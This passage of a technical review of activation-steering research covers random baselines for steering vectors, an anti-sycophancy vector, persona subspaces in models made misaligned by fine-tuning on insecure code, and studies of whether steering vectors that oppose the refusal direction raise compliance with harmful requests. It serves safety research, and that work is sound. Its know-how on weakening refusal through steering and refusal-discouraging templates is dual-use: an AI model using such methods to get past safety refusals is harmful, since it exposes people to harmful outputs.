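| Random signs | 0.0000029 | 0.3 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 | 2,260 |
| First step on the same code, framed as teaching material | 0.0179 | 2,090 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 | 2,150 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 | 2,750 |
| First step on insecure code with shuffled targets | 0.0317 | 3,710 |
| Full weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 | 320 to 430 |

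Every first step on real text exceeds the random vector's average by three to four orders of magnitude. Harmless chat has a higher value than the 2,260 for insecure code, so a large value alone doesn't show that bad code pushes the model towards misalignment. The isotropic null assumes a direction unrelated to the margin, and no gradient computed from text in the same model is unrelated to it. Converting the cosines to Z-scores divides them all by the same number, which leaves their order and relative sizes unchanged.

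The shuffled-target control keeps the tokens of the insecure-code dataset but pairs prompts with the wrong completions. The cosine rose from 0.0194 to 0.0317, whereas the shuffling should have reduced it if it came from learning to answer requests with insecure code. The large cosine therefore cannot depend on the relation between request and answer that the dataset is supposed to teach. Nadaf does not establish what the text directions have in common.

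To isolate the effect of intent, Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code framed as teaching material, test item by test item. Across 75 groups of related prompts, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.99, so subtracting them removed most of what they shared. The remaining difference averaged 0.0014 and was positive in 69% of the groups. When Nadaf randomly flipped the signs of the differences 10,000 times, no result was as extreme. The effect of intent is detectable but only about 7% of the shared level, and it did not carry over to behaviour in these runs. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

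Nadaf's measurements on activations show the same pattern. Nadaf gave the model identical responses after prompts that described the writer as reckless or as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, or 657 times the value for random subspaces. But subspaces built from contrasts in writing style had an overlap of 0.801, so a large multiple of the random value is not specific to persona. Nadaf therefore compared the two kinds of subspace directly and found that 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace.

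For another comparison, Nadaf built a null by putting random weight changes through the same analysis as the real ones. Fine-tuning three models on different kinds of bad advice had shifted their activations in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 after a component common to all three was removed. The isotropic floor in this model's 5,120 dimensions is 0.014. Random weight changes of the same form gave 0.11 after the same removal, eight times that floor, because removing one shared direction from three vectors leaves correlated remainders.

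## Three random baselines for one steering vector

Nadaf's random weight changes gave a higher floor than the isotropic null because they went through the same analysis as the real ones. Luo, Liang and Xuan take a similar approach to steering in *SteerCheck*, released in August 2026. They built one steering vector for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 5,120 dimensions, and compared it with 960 random directions of three kinds. They ran the model with each direction added and measured the effect on its behaviour, then later regenerated all 960 from the saved random seed and computed their cosines with the steering vector.

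The vector is meant to reduce sycophancy. The researchers built it by contrastive activation addition at layer 28 of the model's 40, using pairs in which the non-sycophantic answer begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". Their behaviour score is the model's logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for the non-sycophantic answer minus its logit for the sycophantic one. Adding the vector raised this score by 4.232 on average over 128 test items. For a single item, a rise of that size multiplies the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by about 69.

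### Equal changes to unrelated text

The effect of steering depends on its strength, so a fair comparison needs a rule for setting the strength of each direction. The usual rule is to give all the vectors the same length. But Quemy found that perturbations of equal length can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. A random direction may change a behaviour less than the steering vector does simply because the model's output is barely sensitive to it.

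Luo and colleagues therefore matched directions on how much they change the model's predictions after unrelated prompts. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the next token:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under p. Here p comes from the original model and q from the steered one. For scale, shifting a two-way choice from 50:50 to about 71:29 gives a divergence of 0.1. For each direction, the researchers searched for a multiplier c that brought the average divergence on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens, to between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never used the behaviour score. (*FishBack* (2026) uses "off-target" in another sense, for changes among the tokens that have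 nothing to do with the steered concept.)

For small steps along a unit vector v, the divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to a step in each direction. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive this for steering just before the model's final linear map. In that case, vᵀFv is the variance of the changes that v makes to the logits, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. A step that raises every logit equally has zero variance, so it changes no probability, however long it is.

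The change in a behaviour score s is approximately c times v·∇s, the rate at which the score rises along v. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed κ, a direction has a large effect if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to how much it changes unrelated predictions.

Results at one value of κ may not hold at another. Luo and colleagues found that the effect per unit of √κ varied with the strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a single trained vector steers a model on four tasks, each at a different strength.

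### Three ways to draw a direction

The researchers drew 320 directions from each of three nulls. The first is the isotropic null.

The second baseline uses only the top eight principal components of the activations. Each PCA-subspace direction is a mixture of these eight with independent normal weights. Unlike the covariance-matched null of the previous section, this baseline gives the eight components equal weight and ignores the others.

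The third null rebuilds the steering vector from its own data. Let dᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative one in pair i. The real vector points along the average of the dᵢ. For a sign-randomized direction, a coin flip for each pair decides whether to keep the difference or reverse it:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

This keeps the texts, the activations and the averaging, but removes the consistent labelling of one answer as positive.

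Ronald Fisher proposed tests of this kind in 1935. In *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) illustrates Fisher's method with six of Charles Darwin's pairs of maize plants. In each pair, one plant was cross-fertilized and the other self-fertilized. The six height differences, crossed minus selfed, add up to 4 inches. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign signs to the differences, and 44 of them give a total of at least 4 inches in either direction. The p-value is 44/64, or 0.69, so these six pairs are no evidence that crossing makes plants taller.

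### Which baselines the vector beats

The table compares the three nulls with the real vector's mean effect of 4.232. A null's 95th-percentile effect is the value that only 5% of its directions exceed.

| Null | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th-percentile effect | Directions that beat the real vector | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
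| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 |
| PCA subspace | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 |

The researchers set a threshold of 0.01 in advance. For the first two nulls, none of the 320 draws beat the real vector. This gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/321, which Holm's correction for three tests raises to 0.00935, so the vector passes. For the third null, four draws beat the real vector, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.01558, so it fails. The failure was narrow, since the vector would have passed if only two draws had beaten it.

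The nulls differ because their directions have different cosines with the real vector. Isotropic directions are all nearly perpendicular to it, and their cosines have a standard deviation close to the theoretical 1/√5,120. PCA-subspace directions are often moderately aligned with it. If the real vector lay entirely within the eight-dimensional subspace, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured 0.338 implies that about nine-tenths of the vector's squared length lies in those eight dimensions. Close matches are still rare in the subspace. Under the exact distribution for eight dimensions, fewer than one of the 320 PCA-subspace directions should have a cosine above 0.80.

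About 16 of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.875 with the real vector. The four that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it. So only the third comparison included a substantial number of near-copies of the real vector.

### Why sign-randomized directions stay aligned

It may seem odd that random labels so often produce nearly the same vector as the true ones. *SteerCheck* explains it with a short calculation. Let u be the unit vector along the average contrast. The component of a sign-randomized vector along u is

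(1/n) Σ εᵢ (dᵢ·u)

The signs are independent and average zero, so this component has mean zero and variance Σ(dᵢ·u)²/n². Its standard deviation is rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. By the same argument, the squared length of the whole vector averages Σ‖dᵢ‖²/n², so its typical length is rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine is the component divided by the length, and √n cancels:

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

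Collecting more pairs does not by itself make the randomized directions more nearly perpendicular to the real vector. The flipped contrasts cancel more thoroughly, which shortens the randomized vector, but its component along the real vector shrinks at the same rate. KL matching then scales the whole vector back up.

A² is the share of the contrasts' total squared length that lies along their average direction. It equals the variance formula wᵀΣw / tr Σ from the previous section, with u as the fixed vector and Σ computed from the uncentred contrasts. For the Qwen3-14B vector, A is 0.606, so the share is 37%. A only approximates the measured standard deviation of 0.577, because the formula assumes that the randomized vectors vary little in length.

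Suppose every pair gave the same contrast d, which would be ideal data for a steering vector. Any combination of signs would then produce a multiple of d. After rescaling, about half of the sign-randomized directions would be identical to the real vector and the rest would be its opposite. A would equal 1, and the p-value would be about one half, however strongly the vector steered. Before rescaling, the real vector would be longer than most of the sign-randomized ones, because contrasts with random signs mostly cancel. Matching the directions on KL removes this difference in length.

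The 37% share is not unusually high. The researchers calculated A for three sets of contrasts from two related Qwen models, at seven layers each, and simulated 4,000 sign-randomized directions for each of the 21 cases. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.440 to 0.921, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.979. Researchers who use this null can report A and the cosines without rerunning the model, because both require only the stored activations.

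Balancing the signs, so that exactly half are positive, reduces the alignment because the part that all contrasts share cancels, and only the variation between pairs can produce alignment. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, using eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. However, the usual proof that a sign-flip test is valid requires the sign patterns to form a group, which means, among other things, that multiplying any two patterns gives another pattern in the set. Hemerik warns that a set that isn't a group can produce too many false alarms or too few. Balanced patterns don't form a group, because multiplying one by itself gives all plus signs, which is not balanced.

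*More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (Koning and Hemerik, 2022) constructs sets that satisfy both requirements. With four pairs, one such set is ++++, ++−−, +−+− and +−−+. Every pattern except the first is balanced, and the product of any two patterns is also in the set. But such a set can have no more patterns than there are pairs, which limits how small the p-value can be.

### Validity and power

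A test is valid if it rejects a true null no more often than its stated level, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. Sign-randomized directions retain some alignment, which reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid. Koning and Hemerik describe the same effect in sign-flip tests generally, where part of the signal "leaks" into the null distribution.

The sign-flip test is valid only if the signs are exchangeable, meaning that under the null, reversing any pair's contrast leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Assigning treatments at random guarantees this, and *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) calls a sign-flip test a randomization test when treatments are assigned that way. Without random assignment, exchangeability is an assumption, and it is doubtful here because every non-sycophantic answer in the contrast pairs begins with "No" and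 every sycophantic one with "Yes". Even a model with no representation of sycophancy would have consistently different activations for those two words. If the vector had passed the test, we could have concluded that the pairs share some consistent difference that affects the score, but not that the difference is sycophancy.

Steering vectors sometimes follow the form of an answer instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors to shift a model's judgement of social behaviour between "taboo", "normal" and "expected", which the questions listed as options A, B and C. When they steered with the same vectors after reassigning the letters, the vectors favoured the original letter more than the original meaning under all five reassignments. In one case, the margin for the original letter rose by 3.00 while the margin for the original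 meaning fell by 0.33. The result depends on the task, since meaning had the larger effect on another dataset of moral judgements.

Despite these weaknesses, the sign-randomized null can expose effects that an ordinary random direction would miss. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, then looked for a direction that represents which answer the expert named, to find out whether the models use this information when they explain their own answers. In the strongest case, intervening along the fitted direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Some of this could be because the scrambled-label direction was still partly aligned with the original one, and the cosine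 between them would help to show how much.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared steering vectors with similar nulls at 109 settings, across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random directions of equal length in 96% of settings, for random directions with equal KL in 84%, and for sign-randomized directions in 72.5%. The sign-randomized directions were the hardest to exceed in three of the four models. Raj drew only 20 directions per null, so the individual comparisons are rough, but the overall ranking agrees with the one in *SteerCheck*.

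### How the effect varies with the cosine

The 960 directions cover a wide range of cosines with the steering vector (not with the normal of a classifier's boundary), so they show how steering effects change with alignment. The table sorts 846 of the directions into nine groups by cosine and adds the Z-score that each group's average cosine would have under the isotropic null in 5,120 dimensions.

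| Average cosine with the real vector | Isotropic Z-score | Directions | Mean effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.883 | −63.2 | 31 | −3.404 | −80% |
| −0.491 | −35.1 | 60 | −0.704 | −17% |
| −0.123 | −8.8 | 102 | +1.089 | 26% |
| −0.001 | −0.1 | 374 | +1.230 | 29% |
| 0.120 | 8.6 | 53 | +2.305 | 54% |
| 0.299 | 21.4 | 82 | +3.072 | 73% |
| 0.491 | 35.1 | 63 | +3.596 | 85% |
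| 0.689 | 49.3 | 55 | +3.842 | 91% |
| 0.900 | 64.4 | 26 | +4.125 | 97% |
| 1 (the real vector) | 71.6 | 1 | +4.232 | 100% |

The sign of the direction matters. Adding the opposite of the real vector lowered the score by 3.898, and the mean effect rises with the cosine throughout the table. Within the sign-randomized family, cosine and effect had a rank correlation of 0.94.

But the 102 directions with an average cosine of −0.123 raised the score by 1.089 on average, so their average effect was not to make the model more sycophantic. This is despite a Z-score of nearly −9, which would usually count as overwhelming evidence that a direction opposes the steering vector. The mean effect becomes negative somewhere between cosines of −0.123 and −0.491. Linear interpolation between those two groups puts the crossing near −0.35, a Z-score of about −25.

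The effect is positive because a direction with zero alignment can still change the score. The isotropic directions alone averaged +1.120, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. If the score responded linearly to steering, this average would be close to zero, since a direction and its opposite are equally likely. So most pushes of this strength must raise the score, whatever their direction. Perhaps almost any disturbance weakens the model's preference for answers that begin with "Yes", although *SteerCheck* does not test this. Random directions can change other behaviours too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering the model OLMo along one random direction lowered the measure of social content in its output by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

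At positive cosines, the effect grows quickly at first and then levels off. A cosine of 0.30 already gives 73% of the full effect, and the remaining 0.70 adds only 27 points. KL matching could produce much of this pattern. Suppose vᵀFv is 1 along the real vector and 0.1 along the directions perpendicular to it, with no interaction between them. For a direction with cosine 0.3, it is then

0.3² × 1 + (1 − 0.3²) × 0.1 = 0.181

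To reach the same KL as the real vector, the multiplier c must be 1/√0.181, or 2.35, times as large. The step therefore moves the activations along the real vector by 0.3 × 2.35, or 71%, of the full distance. At equal length it would move them only 30% of that distance, so the profile does not apply to experiments that match directions on length.

The flat top of the curve also means that many quite different directions would beat the isotropic baseline. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 have a mean effect of 3.072, well above the isotropic 95th percentile of 2.349. Exceeding that percentile therefore does not single out the real vector as the direction for this behaviour.

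A separate experiment in *SteerCheck* is closer to the question of boundary normals. *SteerCheck* measured the gradient of the behaviour score, which corresponds to w in a linear probe, and built directions with chosen cosines to it. The mean effect was 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02, 3.42 at 0.10 and 4.27 at 0.20. In 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.02 has a Z-score of only 1.4. The real steering vector had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient, an angle of 81 degrees, so even a vector with a strong effect can be far from the direction of steepest increase.

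The effect-by-cosine profile comes from one behaviour, one layer and one model, and the researchers did not preregister it. They also observed the cosines rather than assigning them, and the three nulls differ in more than alignment. For example, the group at −0.123 almost certainly contains no isotropic directions, because that value is nearly nine standard deviations from the isotropic mean.

Cosines seem to predict effects less well in other experiments. Raj steered with the vector for one behaviour while measuring another, in 1,176 combinations of behaviours, models and depths. The cosine between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines directions along which small changes to a steering vector cause large and erratic changes in behaviour.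 These directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vectors' squared length, and the vectors left after removing them had a cosine above 0.974 with the originals. Yet steering along these directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested.

### Failures on individual items and new data

The researchers also compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 item effects, roughly the fifth percentile, because an average can hide items on which steering backfires. For the real vector this effect was −1.500, so the score fell by 1.5 or more on at least seven items even though the average rose by 4.232. The vector did not beat any of the nulls on this measure, with adjusted p-values of 0.969 (isotropic), 0.872 (PCA subspace) and 0.794 (sign-randomized). The isotropic p-value implies that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well as the real vector. The researchers had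 not established how often this tail test would detect a real advantage, so they do not treat the result as evidence that there is none.

The full criterion in *SteerCheck* requires a vector to beat all three nulls on both the mean and the tail. To find out whether any vector could, *SteerCheck* later tested vectors for continuing English text in French and for reducing toxic language, using the balanced signs described above. The French vectors met the criterion in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the detoxification vector met it only in DeepSeek. None of these three results still met the criterion in a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10, a small relaxation that, in the standard definition, lets the probability of a positive sign vary between about 48% and 52% instead of fixing it at 50%.

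The anti-sycophancy method had mixed results on new data. On 1,024 items from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, steering raised the average score by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B but lowered it by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. DeepSeek did not pass the test either. The researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy in any of the three models.

They then tested Qwen and DeepSeek on 64 science facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. Steering raised the score for correcting mistaken users in both models under each of two scoring methods. In three of these four cases, it also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right, as expected if the vector just made the models more likely to contradict people. The exception was Qwen when the researchers scored complete answer choices. In that case, the score for correcting mistaken users rose, but the number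 of correct answers to them fell from 51 to 50 out of 64.

The ranking of the two models reversed when three human raters judged whether each freely written answer stated the correct fact. When users were mistaken, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, without a loss when users were right. Qwen, which had the better scores, improved by less than 2 points, with a lower confidence bound of −9, so its improvement was not reliable.

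## Does opposition to the refusal direction predict less refusal?

Researchers often check whether a steering vector for some unrelated trait also points against the refusal direction. If it does, adding the vector should make the model comply with more harmful requests. Two studies from 2026 tested this prediction and disagreed. Li and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained most of the differences in compliance between vectors in five of six models. Ong, Sim and colleagues, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found no such relation in three models, one of them also among those six.

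### Nine traits in six models

Li and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They avoided traits that explicitly concern refusal. They steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, each at one layer.

They computed a candidate refusal direction at each layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They kept the candidate whose removal from the activations lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it could make the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on those requests.

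They then steered each model with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 while it answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers complied. The models received the requests as written and also inside two simple templates, called A and B here, that discourage refusal. The effect of a vector is

effect = (compliance at 1.5 − compliance at −1.5) / 3

in percentage points per unit of the multiplier. If a negative cosine with refusal means more compliance, then this effect should have a negative correlation with the cosine. The table gives the regression for template A, which Li and colleagues treat as their main result, and the correlations for the other two settings.

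| Model | Regression slope, template A | r, template A | R², template A | r, plain requests | r, template B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.46 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.82 | −0.94 |
| Llama 7B | −36.52 | −0.93 | 0.87 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.12 | −0.93 | 0.87 | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 7B | −125.19 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.96 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 14B | −180.71 | −0.95 | 0.91 | −0.78 | −0.99 |
| Qwen 32B | −193.40 | −0.94 | 0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |

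Of the 18 correlations, 17 lie between −0.78 and −0.99. The exception is Qwen 3B with template A, where steering changed compliance by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so there was almost no effect to predict. In the other two settings, the average change was more than 3 points, and the same nine cosines predicted the effects well.

The regression slope steepens as the Qwen models get larger, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity to alignment with refusal. With plain requests, however, the slope is between −20 and −30 at all four sizes, so the trend depends on the templates.

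Nine vectors is a small sample, but correlations this strong are unlikely to be due to chance. The usual 95% interval for Qwen 7B's −0.92 runs from −0.98 to −0.66. A bigger concern is that the cosines fall into two groups, with traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness on the negative side and opposition to LGBTQ rights and coordination with other AIs on the positive side. A line through two clusters can fit very well even if the cosine is unrelated to refusal within each cluster. The 18 correlations also aren't independent confirmations, because they all use the same nine traits.

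The sign of the cosine also matched the effect on harmless requests. Steering towards self-awareness, whose vector strongly opposes the refusal direction, reduced the number of harmless requests that the Qwen models refused, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased it.

### Removing the refusal component

Li and colleagues next removed the part of each steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. With r̂ as the unit refusal direction, the new vector is

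v⊥ = v − (v·r̂) r̂

which is exactly perpendicular to r̂. They changed only the steering vector and left the model's own activations alone, so the model could still represent refusal as before.

Steering with the new vectors changed compliance less. Averaged over the three settings, the change shrank by 25% in Llama, 15% in Gemma, 11% in Qwen 3B and between 19% and 20% in the three larger Qwen models.

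The removal test is better evidence of a cause than the correlation because it compares each vector with an edited copy of itself. The trait, training examples, layer, multiplier and requests all stay the same, so any change in the effect must come from the edit. The correlation compares vectors for sycophancy, survival instinct and hallucination, which differ in many ways besides their cosines with refusal. For example, a sycophancy vector might weaken refusal because it makes the model agree with the user, with its negative cosine only a by-product.

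The edit multiplies the vector's length by √(1 − c²), where c is the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. At a cosine of −0.28, this shortens the vector by only 4%, too little to explain most of the drop. A stricter control would remove an equally long component along some other learned direction. If that reduced the effect just as much, the drop would not be specific to the refusal direction.

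The test also shows that most of the effect does not depend on the refusal component being in the vector at the start, since between 75% and 89% of the average change remained after its removal. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance between vectors in five models. If a vector with cosine c changes compliance by −20c points through its refusal component and by −80c points through a second direction, whose alignment with the vectors rises and falls with c, then the correlation between cosine and effect is exactly −1. Yet taking out the refusal component removes only a fifth of the effect.

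Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much remains. Refusal may involve several directions, of which r̂ is only one, or later layers may recreate the refusal component from what is left of the vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead finds the harmful component by optimisation, while requiring that the vector keep its intended effect and not cause too many false refusals. It reports that the component responsible for the loss of safety contributes little to the intended steering. This supports the idea that part of the vector causes the loss, but a component chosen for its effect on safety need not be the one with the largest cosine with r̂.

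### Sixty-seven behaviours and no positive correlation

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour changes many others. They defined 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, humour and strictness of refusal, and built a difference-of-means direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts that express or suppress it. They then tested whether each direction controls its own behaviour. Of the 67 directions, 52 passed in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

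For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate and steered at five strengths within that range. The models answered each of 96 prompts four times at each strength. The prompts came in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of one behaviour's direction on another behaviour is the average slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength.

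The outcome here is how strictly the model refuses rather than how often it complies, so the predicted correlation changes from negative to positive. Directions that point towards refusal should raise the score. The correlations between cosine to the refusal direction and measured change in refusal were −0.085, −0.099 and −0.021 in the three models. All three are close to zero and have the opposite sign to the prediction.

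A second calculation measured each direction's effect as the total change over its range of strengths. This gave correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with 51, 51 and 46 directions. The upper ends of the 95% intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rules out a correlation strong enough for a useful safety check but does not show that the correlation is exactly zero. In an earlier subset of 26 directions for Gemma-3-4B, the correlation was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.24, depending on which measurements and directions Ong and colleagues used. With so few directions, even 0.24 is consistent with no relation.

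Several controls make it unlikely that the measurements are mostly noise. Random directions applied at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007, while the median significant side effect was between 0.20 and 0.25. This check was small, with six combinations and one random seed. Effects calculated from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. On a subset of answers, scores from a judge from another model family had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the main judge's scores. Agreement with a human rater was less consistent. Rank correlations on 15 behaviours ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four met the researchers' criterion of 0.70.

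Cosines were also weak predictors for behaviours other than refusal. Across all pairs of behaviours, the plain cosine explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. Cosine is also symmetric, so it can't capture differences between the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and a cosine can predict at most one of those two signs correctly.

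Replacing the target behaviour's direction with the weights of a linear probe removes this symmetry. Ong and colleagues trained a probe for each behaviour on ordinary text, four or five layers after the steering layer. They also fitted a linear map W that predicts the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's. Their forecast for a direction v and a probe w is the dot product

(Wv)·w

The table compares rank correlations between forecasts and measured effects, averaged over the three models and over new steering directions and new target behaviours.

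| Forecast | Average rank correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two behaviours' directions | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Cosine between the steering direction and the target's probe weights | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| Dot product after mapping the direction to the probe's layer | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Predicting how a direction changes on its way to the probe's layer therefore helps, but the forecasts are still far from precise. It is unclear whether they predict the sign of an effect better than plain cosines do. Among the tenth of effects that each method predicted to be largest, the mapped forecast had the right sign for 68% to 78% and the cosine between directions for 66% to 75%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

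### Why the results might differ

Qwen2.5-7B is in both studies, so the difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. Many other things differ too.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in each correlation | 9 | 46 to 51 |
| Steering layer in Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, with and without templates | 96 prompts, 16 of them borderline-harmful |
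| Outcome | Share of answers that comply | Strictness of refusal |
| Strength | Same multipliers for every vector | Separate range for each direction |
| Predicted sign of r | Negative | Positive |
| r in Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 to −0.96 | −0.02 or −0.11 |

Chance alone does not explain the disagreement, even given the number of vectors. If we reverse the sign of Li's template A result so that a positive value means agreement with the prediction, the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-7B is 0.66 to 0.98. This does not overlap with the interval from Ong and colleagues, which is −0.39 to 0.19. But neither set of traits is a random sample of all possible traits, and nine vectors in two clusters could easily give a stronger correlation than a broader selection.

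A narrower range of cosines would also weaken the correlation. Suppose the effect of a vector is a multiple of its cosine plus unrelated variation. If a study uses vectors whose cosines have only k times the original spread, while the unrelated variation stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = k r / √(1 − r² + k² r²)

For example, halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.92 to 0.76, and cutting the spread to a tenth reduces it to 0.23. The underlying relation is the same but accounts for less of the variation between vectors.

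Neither paper tabulates its cosines with refusal, but the regression limits how widely those in Li's study can vary. A least-squares slope equals r times the standard deviation of the effects, divided by the standard deviation of the cosines. Compliance can change by at most 100 points between the two extreme multipliers, so each effect lies between −33.3 and 33.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, this means that the cosines had a standard deviation of at most about

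0.92 × 33.3 / 125.19 = 0.245

A restricted range could reduce the correlation from 0.92 to 0.19, the upper end of Ong's interval, only if the spread were twelve times smaller, or at most 0.020. Cosine similarities between random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.017. Learned directions usually vary much more than that, so a restricted range probably explains at most part of the difference. Ong and colleagues have released their matrices and analysis code, so the actual spread should be easy to check.

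Random measurement error is not a sufficient explanation either. Ong and colleagues estimate from the agreement between halves of the prompts that noise limits the correlation for a typical target behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.89. A true correlation of 0.92 would then appear as roughly 0.82. But refusal could be noisier than the typical behaviour, since most of their prompts give a model little reason to refuse.

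An imperfect outcome measure can make a geometric relation harder to detect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose activations into a large dictionary of directions, and recorded the smallest strength that raised refusal by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the clearest case. At a deep layer of Gemma-2-9B, however, 46 of 100 features did not reach this threshold at any tested strength, and treating them as tied weakened the correlation from −0.33 to −0.26. The refusal classifier also recognised only 57.5% of refusals because it looked for stock phrases. They argue that these missed refusals probably weakened the correlations further.

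The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that the two outcomes measure different things. Ong's refusal score counts redirecting the user or adding heavy caveats as refusal, and it averages over prompts that include coding and creative writing. About 64% of the variance in all the side effects Ong measured follows a single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal strictness follows this pattern more strongly than roughly four-fifths of the behaviours do. A direction that makes answers longer and more cautious could therefore raise the refusal score regardless of its cosine with the refusal direction. This explanation fits the two Gemma models less well, because their refusal is only loosely connected to the pattern.

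The templates are a less likely cause, because Li's correlations were also strong for plain requests. Those requests were clearly harmful, though, while Ong's requests were borderline at most. Ong and colleagues caution that their prompts do not test resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass refusal.

The two refusal directions may also differ. Li derived theirs by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, and selected it for its control over refusal. Ong appears to have derived theirs, like their other directions, from paired prompts that express or suppress the behaviour. Two directions that both change refusal can still have a low cosine with each other, so a vector could oppose one without opposing the other. A difference in steering layer could have a similar effect.

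Differences in steering strength probably matter less. The correlation in Ong's data was near zero or slightly negative, whether measured per unit of strength or over each direction's full range.

Neither study varies these factors one at a time. A direct test would steer Qwen2.5-7B with Ong's 46 directions, use Li's harmful requests and judge, and compute each direction's cosine with both refusal directions. Repeating this at layers 13 and 19 would separate the effect of the layer from that of the prompts.

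### A low cosine is not a safety guarantee

A vector can reduce refusal without opposing the refusal direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that steering in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, increased compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. In the effect-by-cosine profile in *SteerCheck*, directions with almost no alignment also changed the behaviour score.

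Both studies of refusal would mostly miss such an effect, because they measure the slope from negative to positive steering strengths. Suppose compliance is 0% without steering and rises to 10% whether one adds v or subtracts it. The slope is then zero, as a cosine of zero predicts, even though steering in either direction makes the model less safe.

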